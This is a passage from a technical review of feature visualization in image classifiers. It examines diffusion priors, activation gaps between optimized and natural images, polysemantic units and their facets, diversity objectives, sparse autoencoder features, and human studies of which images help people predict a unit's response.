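The raters did not score real examples. Zhou and colleagues used the top four ImageNet images for each feature to set the target activation and showed some of them for visual comparison. Their study therefore supports EnergyDPS over two other ways to generate images, but does not show whether EnergyDPS is better than looking at photographs.

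The ratings also measure whether people see a clear concept, not whether the feature responds to that concept. Four sharp pictures of faces would score well even if the feature responded only to eyes. A stronger test would check whether the raters' descriptions predict the feature's activation on new photographs.

### Content that the prior supplies

Even a perfect sampler for $q_\beta$ can add things such as the clock's dial, which is the main objection to a learned prior. The distribution reweights natural images only by their activation, so its samples at any given activation have the same mix of content as natural images at that activation. If 95% of the natural images that activate an eye unit at 10 also contain a mouth, so will 95% of the samples from $q_\beta$ at that activation.

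Retrieving real examples that activate the unit above a cutoff has the same property. The proposed distribution avoids the problems of a sharp cutoff, and a generator can produce more examples than a finite dataset contains. But neither separates what causes the unit to respond from what only correlates with its response, which optimization with a weak constraint is meant to do.

Zhou and colleagues provide evidence that activation alone leaves much of the content undetermined. They added a second source of guidance, which rewarded images for matching a text about a great white shark. In four images, the match with the text rose from 4.2 to 40.8, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. The content changed greatly. They use this result to argue against objectives from outside the network. But the prior also comes from outside the network, and its influence on the image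 combines with the unit's in the same way. The logarithm of the combined distribution is

$$\log p(x) + \beta\, a(x) + \eta f(x) + \text{constant},$$

where $f$ is the match with the text and $\eta$ is its weight. A different $p$ could therefore change the content at the same activation, just as the text did.

Changing the prior is one way to check for this. If a detail appears with several priors trained on different data, it is more likely to come from the unit. Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. One automatic score for image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and another hardly changed. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. But the check requires knowing whether each feature's images still showed the same concept, and they did not report this.

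In a similar experiment in *VITAL*, adding photographs from other classes to the reference images lowered the share of optimized images that CLIP recognized.

| Photographs from outside the class | ResNet-50 gives the intended label | CLIP gives the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

The added photographs evidently changed what the images showed, but ResNet-50 still gave almost all of them the intended label. A correct label or a high activation for the whole image is therefore weak evidence that everything in the image matters to the unit.

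A more direct check is to apply the occlusion test for photographs to a detail $d$ of the optimized image. The share of the activation that is lost is

$$\frac{a(x) - a(x_{\setminus d})}{a(x)},$$

where $x_{\setminus d}$ is the image without the detail. Suppose that an image of a face activates a unit at 16. If the activation is 15.8 without the mouth and 2 without the eyes, the losses are about 1% and 88%. The mouth then probably came from the prior, and the eyes are what the unit responds to in this image.

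The result of removing a detail from an image depends on what replaces it. A gray patch introduces edges that may change the activation. Filling the gap with a diffusion model looks more natural, but if the removed detail was a mouth, the model may draw another one. Trying several replacements is safer, as is covering other regions of the same size for comparison. Removing one eye may have little effect if the other is enough to activate the unit, so the check should also test removing combinations of details.

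Zhou and colleagues did not test their images in this way, but one of their examples shows why it would help. At low activations, the images for one feature showed green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court, and often no clear ball. At high activations, they consistently showed a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. The court may weakly activate the feature on its own, or it may appear because the diffusion model has learned that balls and courts go together. Removing the lines and green surface from the images without a ball would help distinguish these explanations.

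A prior can also leave out something that activates the unit. Zhou and colleagues concede that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network. Removing details from the finished image cannot reveal a pattern that was never in it. A researcher would have to weaken the prior and see what else appears, but this may bring back the noise it was meant to exclude.

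## Why optimized images exceed every activation seen on real data

Optimized images often activate a unit far more strongly than any image in a dataset, mainly because images have so many dimensions. Photographs vary in almost all of them at once, including many that don't affect the unit, whereas gradient ascent changes only those that raise the activation.

### One direction among 150,528

Suppose a unit computes $w \cdot x$, where $w$ has length 1, and the dataset is pure noise. Each of the 150,528 numbers in an image is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit's activation on a random image then has the same distribution, whatever the direction of $w$. A draw from this distribution exceeds 4.8 about once in 1.28 million times, so the highest activation in a dataset the size of the ImageNet training set is about 4.8.

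The length of an image is the square root of the sum of its squared values, which for these samples is typically $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$. An input of the same length that points along $w$ is $388w$, and it scores 388, or 81 times as much as the best sample. The share of the best sample's squared length that lies along $w$ is only

$$\frac{4.8^2}{388^2} \approx 0.00015,$$

or about 0.015%. The remaining 99.985% has no effect on the unit, so nearly everything visible in the best sample is incidental.

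A larger dataset barely helps:

| Number of samples | Activation of the best sample |
|---|---|
| 640 | about 3.0 |
| 50,000 | about 4.1 |
| 1.28 million | about 4.8 |
| 1.28 billion | about 6.0 |

Finding a sample that scores 388 by chance would take a number of draws more than 32,000 digits long. Gradient ascent reaches 388 easily because the gradient is $w$ at every image. It passes the best sample very early, since moving a typical sample along $w$ by 1.2% of its length raises its activation by 4.8.

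Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built units of this kind by taking a filter that covers the whole image and setting its weights to the pixel values of a picture, such as the *Mona Lisa*. Standard activation maximization recovered the picture, with some distortion. The paper shows the results after 6 or 32 steps, because longer runs gave similar but oversaturated images.

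### How photographs differ from noise

Neighboring pixels in photographs are correlated, so photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. Let $p$ be the share of their total variance that lies along $w$. If the activations are still normally distributed, an image of typical length along $w$ exceeds the best of 1.28 million photographs by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{4.8\sqrt{p}}.$$

The factor is 81 for the noise samples, where $p$ is 1/150,528. It is 2.1 for a broad pattern with 1% of the variance and about 2,100 for a fine pattern with a hundred-millionth of the variance.

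If a unit weights the broad and fine patterns equally and the two vary independently, the fine pattern therefore causes about a millionth of the variance in the unit's activation on photographs. But it makes up half of the squared length of the unconstrained optimized image.

Other differences make the gap smaller. Networks learn their weights from photographs, which contain curves and eyes, so the best photograph probably scores higher than a normal distribution would predict. Many units also depend on only part of the image. A first-layer filter in InceptionV1 takes 7 by 7 pixels in three colors as input, or 147 numbers, and a noise patch of that size has a typical length of 12.1. The ideal patch scores 12.1 and the best of 1.28 million random patches scores 4.8, a much smaller gap than for a unit that depends on the whole image.

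Pixel values are also limited. If each must lie between −1 and 1, the best image sets every value to the extreme that matches the sign of its weight, and the activation is the sum of the absolute weights. For weights drawn at random from a normal distribution and scaled to length 1, this sum is about 310, so the limit lowers the maximum only a little. For a unit that depends on a single pixel value, the maximum is 1, which many photographs would reach.

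### Growth through ReLU layers

Most units are not linear, but those in networks like InceptionV1 can still reach very high activations. The function that replaces negative totals with zero, called *ReLU*, has no upper limit. If a network has only weighted sums, ReLU and max pooling, and no added constants, then

$$a(cx) = c\,a(x) \quad \text{for any } c > 0,$$

because each layer passes on the factor $c$ unchanged. Doubling the contrast of an image doubles every activation. With added constants this is no longer exact, but once the contrast is high enough, the activation still changes in a straight line as contrast increases further.

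Higher contrast alone cannot produce a very large gap in activation between valid optimized images and real ones. If the pixel values of a photograph typically differ from mid-gray by a quarter of the allowed range, its contrast can only about double before all the pixels reach black or white. The rest of the gap must come from a pattern that activates the unit more strongly at the same contrast.

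*Saturation* limits the gap. A unit that ends in the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ cannot output more than 1, so if a photograph already activates it at 0.99, optimization can add at most 0.01. The same is true of a class probability. The total $z$ can keep growing, so whether the gap is large can depend on whether a researcher measures $z$ or the final output.

*Layer normalization*, common in transformers, also limits how far optimized images can exceed real ones. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so scaling all the activations up together has no effect. Before any learned rescaling, a layer with 768 activations then always has a length of about 27.7. A unit whose activation is the layer's component along one direction therefore cannot exceed 27.7. If the unit's activations on real images follow a standard normal distribution,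 this limit is about six times the highest activation expected over 1.28 million photographs. *Batch normalization*, which ResNet-50 uses, imposes no such limit after training, because it then uses a fixed mean and standard deviation.

### Measured gaps in image networks

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared activations from optimized images and photographs for 45 channels of InceptionV1. They optimized images with the 2017 recipe and selected the photographs that activated each channel most strongly from the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set. The optimized images almost always produced activations about ten times as high. The figure for photographs is an average over many top images for each channel, but their activations differed so little that the highest was probably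 not much above the average.

The channel activation in this comparison was the mean over the grid. Optimized images for whole channels often repeat a pattern, so repetition may explain part of the gap. In the earlier example, the clock photograph activated a curve channel at 30 in four of 784 positions. An image that activated the channel at 30 in 40 positions would have ten times the mean, even though no position would exceed the level seen in the real photograph.

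An experiment by Geirhos and colleagues on ResNet-50 shows that repetition is not the whole explanation. They added a second filter to each of the 512 units in one layer. This filter outputs zero at every position unless its input exceeds the highest level they had recorded on photographs. The network's accuracy on photographs did not change, but the optimized images of all 512 units became nearly identical. Optimization had pushed past the range seen on photographs and activated the added filters, which then determined what the images showed. The researchers describe the gap between activations on photographs and on optimized images as large but do not give a ratio.

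The gap was smaller in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and for some units a photograph activated the unit slightly more than the optimized image did. This fits the calculation for correlated pixels, in which the expected gap is largest for fine patterns that vary little in photographs. Adversarial training discourages units from responding to those patterns.

Strong constraints can also keep an optimized image from activating a unit more than real images do. In the *VITAL* comparison, for example, MACO images usually activated a hidden unit less than one of its top photographs did.

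### Neurons in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have also tried to drive living neurons beyond their natural range. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a living neuron's firing rate, so Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, used an artificial network as a substitute. They showed 640 pictures to two macaque monkeys and recorded from area V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex. They then fitted a model to predict each recording site's firing rate from the activations of AlexNet, an image classifier. For each site, they ran 700 steps of gradient ascent on the predicted rate from each of five random starts, and showed the monkeys the five resulting images on later days.

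In one monkey, 29 of 45 sites (64%) had a higher firing rate for at least one of their five optimized images than for any of the 640 pictures. In the other monkey, 12 of 17 sites (about 70%) did. The five images for each site looked similar even though they came from different starting points.

Bashivan and colleagues also tried to activate one site while keeping all the others at baseline. With this requirement, the share of sites driven beyond their natural maximum fell to 31% and 29%. Some of the activation in the first experiment may therefore have come from patterns that also activate neighboring sites.

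*Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019), the journal version of the study, reports the same effect and describes it as pushing neurons "beyond naturally occurring levels". But the comparison set was narrow. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the recordings, the 640 pictures were gray-scale renderings of 64 objects on unrelated natural backgrounds. In the noise example, the best of 640 samples scores 3.0 and the best of 1.28 million scores 4.8, so some photographs outside the set might have driven the neurons as strongly as the synthesized images did.

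*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* applies gradient ascent to models of macaque neurons and ranks a much larger set of over a million naturalistic images by the activity these models predict. It searches for the images that activate a neuron least as well as those that activate it most. The ranking has to rely on the models because an experimenter cannot show an animal a million images during one recording.

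In 2019, Ponce and colleagues also synthesized images for living neurons in monkeys, and Walker and colleagues did so in mice. *XDream* presents a method that needs no gradient or model of the neuron. A generator produces images from codes, the animal sees them, and an algorithm uses the measured firing rates to propose new codes. The paper's motivation is that experimenters have mostly tested images they chose by hand, so other images may drive a neuron more strongly.

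*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* notes that its generator can produce unnatural images that resemble no object, because much of its space of codes was not used in training. The result of a search may also depend on the generator. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, the experimenters ran two searches for the same neuron at once, using a different generator for each. They mixed the two sets of images at random so that changes in the animal's state or the recording quality would affect both searches equally.

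Experiments on people use brain scans, which measure whole regions rather than single neurons. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* selected the 40 of 72,000 natural images with the highest predicted response and synthesized images for the same regions. The measured responses broadly followed the intended ones. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, made images using gradient ascent with random transformations and Fourier coordinates. In four of five regions, images made for the region produced a higher average response than images made for the others, though not every difference was statistically significant. They did not compare these images with photographs, so their result shows that the images were selective but not whether they exceeded natural responses.

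### A purer feature or an unfamiliar input

In the noise example, the image $388w$ is exactly the pattern the unit responds to, without the noise in the best sample, so its record activation is no reason to distrust it. If real units behaved the same way, an optimized image would activate a unit more than any photograph does because it would show the preferred feature in a purer form.

Training, however, controls a unit's behavior only on images like those in the training set. Elsewhere, the unit may respond to something quite different. Consider a unit with activation

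$$a = s + 10\max(0,\; s + 5t - 10),$$

where $s$ is the strength of eyes in the image and $t$ is the strength of fine stripes. Suppose that in photographs $s$ never exceeds 5 and $t$ never exceeds 1. The second term is then always zero, and the unit simply measures eyes.

Gradient ascent from a gray image first strengthens the eyes. When $s$ passes 10, twice its natural maximum, the second term becomes positive, and strengthening stripes then raises the activation far more than strengthening eyes. Among images with $s^2 + t^2 = 20^2$, the activation is highest at $s = 4.3$ and $t = 19.5$, where it reaches 924. That image shows mostly stripes, although stripes don't affect the unit's response to any photograph.

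Geirhos and colleagues deliberately built filters that work this way. Ordinary training favors neither adding nor removing such a term, because a term that is zero on every training image does not affect the error. It is unclear how often trained networks contain such terms.

The V4 results are evidence that optimized images contain a purer version of the feature. Bashivan and colleagues optimized the images on a model based on AlexNet, and a pattern that worked only because AlexNet responds oddly to unfamiliar inputs would be unlikely to make a monkey's neuron fire faster than it did for any natural image tested. At about a third of the sites, however, none of the optimized images exceeded the natural maximum. The model's predictions for unfamiliar images may have been wrong at those sites, or natural images may already have driven the neuron close to its highest possible rate.

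In standard image networks, the evidence favors the explanation that optimized images are unlike the images the network was trained on. The gap between activations on optimized and real images shrinks when training or constraints suppress fine patterns, so these patterns probably account for much of it. Geirhos and colleagues also found that optimized images and photographs of the same class produce very different activations in most layers of InceptionV1.

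Both explanations can be true of the same image. It may show the right feature at a strength that no photograph reaches, along with patterns that matter only at that strength. The activation is a single number, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

### Stopping the ascent at the natural maximum

A researcher can remove the difference in activation by stopping the ascent when the image activates the unit as much as the best photograph does. This works in the example with eyes and stripes, where the image at an activation of 5 contains eyes and no stripes. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that stopping below a threshold might defeat their added filters, although someone who expected this could adapt them.

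Borowski and colleagues optimized images for InceptionV1 to match the activations of photographs. Compared with ordinary optimized images, these had much less color contrast and looked no more like the photographs. They hardly resembled meaningful features.

We would expect the low contrast from the noise example. An ascent that starts from uniform gray and stops at an activation of 4.8 produces $4.8w$, which is the right pattern at 1.2% of the typical contrast. This does not explain why the images were hard to recognize, since $4.8w$ is a fainter copy of $388w$. In a trained network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes, so the ascent may add up many weak patterns and reach the natural maximum before anything recognizable has formed.

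Another way to match the activation is to finish the ascent and then fade the image toward gray. If activation is proportional to contrast and the optimized image's activation is ten times the natural maximum, fading the image to a tenth of its contrast lowers its activation to that maximum. The faded image keeps the finished pattern, while the image from the interrupted run may show something else, so matching the activation does not determine what the image shows.

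Matching the activations seen on real data also does not make an optimized image natural. In the noise example, $4.8w$ has a length of 4.8, whereas typical samples have a length of about 388. Zhou and colleagues list "typical set mismatch" among the biases of activation maximization. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network as a detector to distinguish photographs from optimized images at 15 stages of the ascent, from early noise to the finished result. The detector was right on 99.5% of images it had not seen, and on 99.2% of images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50, where the activation gap is smaller.

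A fairer comparison would match optimized images to the top photographs in contrast as well as activation. Guided diffusion does this approximately when a researcher tunes it to reach the photographs' activation. If the matched images still show the feature seen at record activations, pushing activation past the natural maximum probably strengthens that feature without changing it. If the feature appears only above that maximum, as the stripes do, it doesn't show how the unit responds to photographs.

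## Units that respond to several kinds of input

An optimized image shows one kind of input that activates a unit strongly, but many units respond strongly to several kinds. In an image classifier, the output for "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of vegetables and to a shop front seen from a parking lot, which look very different. Each of these kinds of input is a *facet* of the unit. The facets of a grocery-store output all belong to one concept, whereas a *polysemantic* unit responds to unrelated things, such as digital clocks and cauliflowers. Activation maximization has the same difficulty with both, because each run returns only one image, while several kinds of image activate the unit strongly.

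### A maximum or a sum

What that image shows depends on how the unit combines its facets. Let $f$ and $g$ be the activations of two detectors in lower layers, one for vegetables and one for shop fronts. If the unit outputs the larger of the two, $a = \max(f, g)$, its gradient is

$$\nabla a = \nabla f \;\text{ if } f > g, \qquad \nabla a = \nabla g \;\text{ if } g > f.$$

If $f$ is larger at the start, each step strengthens the vegetables and nothing pushes the image toward a shop front. The starting image therefore determines which facet appears.

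Repeating the run from new random noise may not reveal the other facet. Suppose $f = w_1 \cdot x + 2.3$ and $g = w_2 \cdot x$, where the weights have length 1 and are at right angles. On the noise images from the earlier example, $f$ exceeds $g$ about 95% of the time, so the probability that ten runs all show vegetables is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Yet the two facets can reach almost the same activation, about 390 and 388 for images of typical length.

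If the unit adds the detectors instead, $a = f + g$, the gradient is $\nabla f + \nabla g$ and each step strengthens both. Among images of length $\rho$, the activation is highest at

$$x^* = \rho\,\frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

When an image mixes two facets, each detector reaches only 71% of the level it could reach alone, but their sum is 41% higher than for an image of one facet. The search ends at this mixture from any starting point, even if no real image contains both facets.

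If no photograph activates both detectors at once, photographs cannot show whether a unit takes the maximum of their outputs, $f$ and $g$, or the sum. The two are equal whenever neither output is negative and at least one is zero. Photographs can still show that the unit responds to both kinds of input.

Real networks show signs of both rules. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, blended pairs of photographs from one class and started the optimization from each blend. As the maximum rule predicts, the results for "ostrich" showed either large heads against a blue sky or distant birds on a plain, not a hybrid of the two. A hidden unit in one of the last layers behaved more like a sum. Optimization produced something like a turtle with goggles whether it started from an average of human faces or an average of automobiles.

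The real images that activated this hidden unit included pictures of turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells and trucks. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether the unit combined several concepts or responded to one thing the images shared, such as a round outline resembling goggles. So an image that looks like a mixture does not prove that the unit is polysemantic.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) studies a clearer case, channel 1660 of a ResNet-50. The real image patches that activate this channel most strongly come from pictures of digital clocks and of cauliflowers, and its optimized image, made with MACO, contains parts of both.

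### Starting from clusters of real images

If the starting image decides the facet, a researcher can choose starting images that cover the facets. Nguyen and colleagues did this as follows:

1. Collect real images for the unit. For a class output, they took all of the roughly 1,300 training images of the class. For a hidden unit, they took the 1,000 of 50,000 validation images that activated it most.
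2. Record the activations that each image produces in a high layer of the network, typically a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Reduce each list to 50 numbers and then to a point on a plane, so that similar images lie close together.
4. Divide the points into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 images nearest the center of each cluster, and start activation maximization from that average.

For the "grocery store" output, this method produced separate images of several kinds of produce, a scene with a cashier and the outside of a store. For "bell pepper", it produced a single red pepper on a white background, green peppers on the plant and several other scenes. Averaging 15 images worked better than using a single image or averaging 50 or more. The average is a blur that mainly sets the layout of colors, and the optimization often adds details that differ from those in the photographs.

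The search does not always stay near its starting point. The images that strongly activated the "ostrich" output included a cluster of mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes, but the search that started from their average ended at ostriches. Searches that started from stuffed or cut-open peppers produced whole ones. Perhaps the network had never learned to connect stuffing with peppers, or perhaps a much wider range of starting points leads to whole peppers than to stuffed ones. In the second case, the unit could still respond to a facet that is missing from the optimized images.

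In another run, the search for "fishing reel" started from a photograph of a fish and added more fish instead of a reel. This suggests that the network treats fish as evidence for reels, probably because the two appear together in photographs.

Clustering cannot supply a facet that is absent from the collected images. If a unit adds the outputs of its detectors, optimization may lead to the same mixture from every starting point. Someone also has to choose the number of clusters. *Feature Visualization* describes this approach as having limited success and proposes a method that needs no real images.

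### Rewarding images for being different

This method optimizes several images at once and adds a *diversity term* that rewards them for differing. To compare the images, it uses the *Gram matrix*, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions. If $F_i^{(m)}(p)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$ for image $m$, the entries of the matrix are

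$$G_{ij}^{(m)} = \sum_p F_i^{(m)}(p)\, F_j^{(m)}(p).$$

Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix describes which patterns an image contains but not where they are. Moving a pattern across the image hardly changes it. The diversity term writes each matrix as a list of numbers, $\mathrm{vec}(G)$, and adds up the negative cosine similarities of all pairs:

$$C = -\sum_m \sum_{n \neq m} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G^{(m)}) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(G^{(n)})}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G^{(m)}) \rVert \, \lVert \mathrm{vec}(G^{(n)}) \rVert}.$$

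The search then maximizes the activations of all the images plus $\lambda C$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the term.

A small example shows how the pressure to differ can create the unrelated content that *Feature Visualization* reports. Suppose that a layer has one channel for fur and one for eyes, and that two images each activate the fur channel at 3 in two positions. Their Gram matrices are identical, so $C = -2$. If one image gains an eye that activates the eye channel at 3 in another position, the matrices become

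$$\begin{pmatrix} 18 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 18 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their cosine similarity is 0.89, and $C$ rises to −1.79. Adding the eye improves the objective unless it lowers the unit's activation by more than $0.21\lambda$, so the search will add it even if the unit does not respond to eyes.

A detail missing from one of the images is therefore better evidence than a detail that is present. If an image without eyes activates the unit strongly, the unit does not need eyes to respond. Eyes that do appear in an image may be there only because the other images lack them. The occlusion test described earlier can check whether they affect the activation.

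The single optimized image for unit 143 of layer mixed4a in InceptionV1, discussed earlier, looked like the top of a dog's head. Diverse optimized images without eyes showed that the unit did not need eyes, and one with upward-curving edges showed that it did not need the outline of a head. The remaining explanation was that the unit responds to fur texture, which the real images supported.

The diverse images for unit 55 of layer mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars, and the unit does respond to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. A broader description covered all the images for unit 143, but no obvious description covers both a fox's face and a car body. *Feature Visualization* takes such units as a sign that neurons are not necessarily the right parts of a network to interpret.

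The diversity term can also produce images that mix kinds of input a person would want to see separately. For example, unit 9 of layer mixed5a responds to several types of ball, but its diverse images do not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. Clusters of real images separate them more naturally.

Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey lists other ways to get varied images: adding noise at every step, blocking some paths in the backward pass, and activating a second unit together with the one under study. For example, activating a "bird" output together with "apron" or with "candles" gives two different pictures of birds, though part of each picture comes from the second unit. Guided diffusion also gives varied images, because each run draws a new sample.

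*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) argues that earlier methods underestimated the variety of images that activate a unit, even in fairly low layers. In the network VGG-19, it found units that respond to a periodic texture wherever its stripes fall, and units that tolerate small local distortions of their preferred pattern. Because this variety is continuous, a handful of images can show only a sample of it.

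### Facets that the top photographs hide

Real examples can also hide a facet when the images that activate a unit most are all of one kind. Suppose that a corpus contains 10,000 photographs of cats and 10,000 of cars that activate the same unit. Their activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 10 for cats and 9 for cars. Cars make up half of the images that activate the unit, but there is about an 83% chance that none appear among the nine with the highest activations.

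The two kinds are equally common in the band of activations from 9 to 10. About one in a thousand random samples of ten images from this band would contain no cars. This is another reason to sample from bands of activation, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* does with ten equal intervals.

A longer list of top images can also reveal that a unit responds to several kinds of input. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines the 50 samples with the highest activations and shows one neuron's top samples in rows. The neuron responds strongly to people in the first two rows and to brackets in the last. If the rows are in order of activation, a shorter list would have suggested that the neuron responds only to people.

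Clustering makes a long list of example images easier to read. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) clustered the 100 images that most activated neuron 35, which separated apples from sports. Three more images contained a net-like pattern. The neuron's optimized image was unreadable, but images optimized for each cluster's direction in activation space looked more like real pictures of apples and sports.

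*PURE* (2024) split the 100 images that most activated each of 2,048 neurons into two clusters and used CLIP to measure how similar the images were. Splitting increased the similarity within clusters for most neurons, but this is weak evidence that they are polysemantic, since dividing almost any set into two groups of similar images has that effect. The much larger increase for a few hundred neurons is better evidence. Two clusters were too few for at least one neuron, which seemed to respond to three kinds of input.

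Neurons in language models can also respond to several kinds of input. *NeuronScope* (2026) clustered pieces of text that activate one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and found several well-separated groups.

### Grouping images by what caused the activation

Images that look different may still activate a unit for the same reason. In *SALVE*, for example, the top images for a sparse autoencoder's "tower" feature show both churches and petrol pumps, which have little in common except a tall, column-like shape. Clustering these images by appearance or subject might make the feature seem to have two meanings when it has one.

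*DUNE* therefore groups images by how the units in the layer below contribute to the neuron's activation. For each image, it lists each lower unit's contribution, which is the unit's activation times its weight. Suppose a neuron has weights of 2, 2 and 1 on three lower units. An image that activates those units at 5, 0 and 1 gives the list (10, 0, 1), and one that activates them at 0, 5 and 1 gives (0, 10, 1). Both lists total 11, but their cosine similarity is only 0.01, so the two images activate the neuron mostly through different lower units.

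After clustering these lists, *DUNE* replaces the neuron with one subunit per cluster. It divides the original weights among the subunits so that the subunits' totals always add up to the neuron's. In the last layer of DINOv2, it split a neuron with unrelated top images into subunits whose top images were more coherent. The method relies on different concepts reaching the neuron through different lower units. If the layer below has already merged two concepts, their contributions may be too similar for the clustering to separate.

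Hesse and colleagues used class labels to split channels in a similar way, and then optimized images for the parts. On average, each new channel's activation was 114% or 125% of the original for its own kind of image and slightly negative for the other kind. Splitting channel 1660 made the clock and the cauliflower more separate in the MACO images, although faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock channel's image. The optimized images of the parts therefore matched the real images better than the optimized image of the original channel had.

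### What changes with sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders should have a similar effect if they divide polysemantic neurons into features with one meaning each. In InceptionV1, neuron 359 of layer mixed3b responds to curves at two very different orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found that an autoencoder represented this neuron mainly with three features. Two of them each responded to curves at one orientation, and the third responded to both. A stronger penalty on the number of active features weakened the third feature, so that feature may have been a failure of the autoencoder. The paper offers such cases as examples and does not claim to have tested the trend systematically.

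Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They used EnergyDPS to make four images for each of 100 neurons and 100 features of DINOv3, and GPT-5.4 rated each set on the four-point scale from their other study. Neurons averaged 2.24 and features 2.90, and 28% of the neurons and 74% of the features scored above 2.5. They also show one neuron whose top photographs had little in common and for which three methods of generating images gave three different results.

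As in that study, a high rating does not show that the images match what the unit responds to, since four images of one facet would score well even if they left out the others. A low rating for a polysemantic neuron could mean that the sampler had correctly shown several of its facets. The comparison used a single AI model as the rater, and Zhou and colleagues call it a small pilot.

Real images support the same conclusion. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), the top images for CLIP's own units looked polysemantic, while those for selected autoencoder features showed a clear attribute, such as blond hair or a water background. Yamauchi and colleagues' results, described earlier, are mixed. Features did better than neurons in a vision transformer but not in ResNet-50.

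Different measures of a feature's interpretability can disagree. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared common measures for vision autoencoders with a score based on prediction. A language model described a feature from captions of image patches and their activations, then used the description to predict activations on other images. The researchers had checked this score in a user study. The common measures did not correlate with it or with one another, so an autoencoder that does well on one measure may still have features that people find hard to describe.

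A single continuous property can also be split across several features. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) re-examined the curve detectors in InceptionV1 and found that neurons and autoencoder features both divide the continuous range of orientations into separate pieces, while a group of directions treated as one unit covered the whole range. The optimized and natural images for a single feature could agree perfectly, both showing a curve at one angle, without revealing that the feature is part of a larger family.

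None of these studies measured whether optimized and natural images agree better for features than for neurons. A direct test would be to show people the optimized and natural sets for each unit, mixed with sets from other units, and count how often people pair the sets correctly. The natural set would have to include images that activate the unit less strongly. Otherwise both sets could miss the same facet and still be counted as agreeing.

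## Which images help people predict a unit's response

Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict which of two new images will activate it more. In 2020, Borowski and colleagues showed people either natural exemplars or optimized images for a unit and measured how often people predicted correctly with each kind. Earlier, similar experiments had asked people to predict a network's final output, not the activation of a unit inside it.

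### Choosing between two photographs

In each trial, two new photographs appeared in the middle of the screen. One activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and the other very weakly. Beside them were nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant clicked on the photograph they expected to activate the channel more, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned which answer was right. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

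The reference images in a trial were either all photographs or all optimized images made with the 2017 recipe. For the weak references, the optimization lowered the activation instead of raising it. In a control condition, participants saw no reference images.

The two photographs to choose between came from the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. The strong one was among the 110 with the highest activation, and the weak one was among the 20 with the lowest. Borowski and colleagues measured activation before the network replaces negative totals with zero, so the weak photograph had one of the most negative responses rather than merely lacking the feature. They chose such clear cases to find out how well people could do at best.

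The first experiment covered 45 channels and had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks. They chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs as references and in 82% with optimized images. Without references, their accuracy was close to 50%. On the trials they got right, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more often very confident. In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, participants chose correctly in 91% of trials with photographs and 72% with optimized images.

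The accuracies understate the gap, because people who guess are right half the time. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, an accuracy of $p$ means that they knew the answer in a fraction $2p - 1$ of trials. In the second experiment, that would be 82% of trials with photographs and 44% with optimized images.

### Experts, hand-picked channels and single images

In the second experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between the 10 experts and the 13 non-experts, so the result does not show that optimized images are harder to read for people who have never worked with them. Both groups did better with photographs than with optimized images. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

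Testing random channels might also put optimized images at a disadvantage, since publications tend to show the units whose optimized images are clearest. The first experiment therefore included nine hand-picked channels among its 45, mostly ones that *Feature Visualization* presents as easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on these channels. The difference was not significant for either kind of reference image alone, though an analysis of both kinds together found a small effect. Photographs were still more helpful than optimized images for the hand-picked channels.

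The second experiment also varied the number of reference images. Participants saw either one or nine strong references, with or without the same number of weak ones. With only one strong reference, accuracy was 73% for a photograph and 64% for an optimized image (the paper's abstract gives 65%). This single-image condition is the closest to the many publications that show one optimized image per unit. Accuracy was higher with photographs in all four arrangements, and additional images raised it more when they were photographs.

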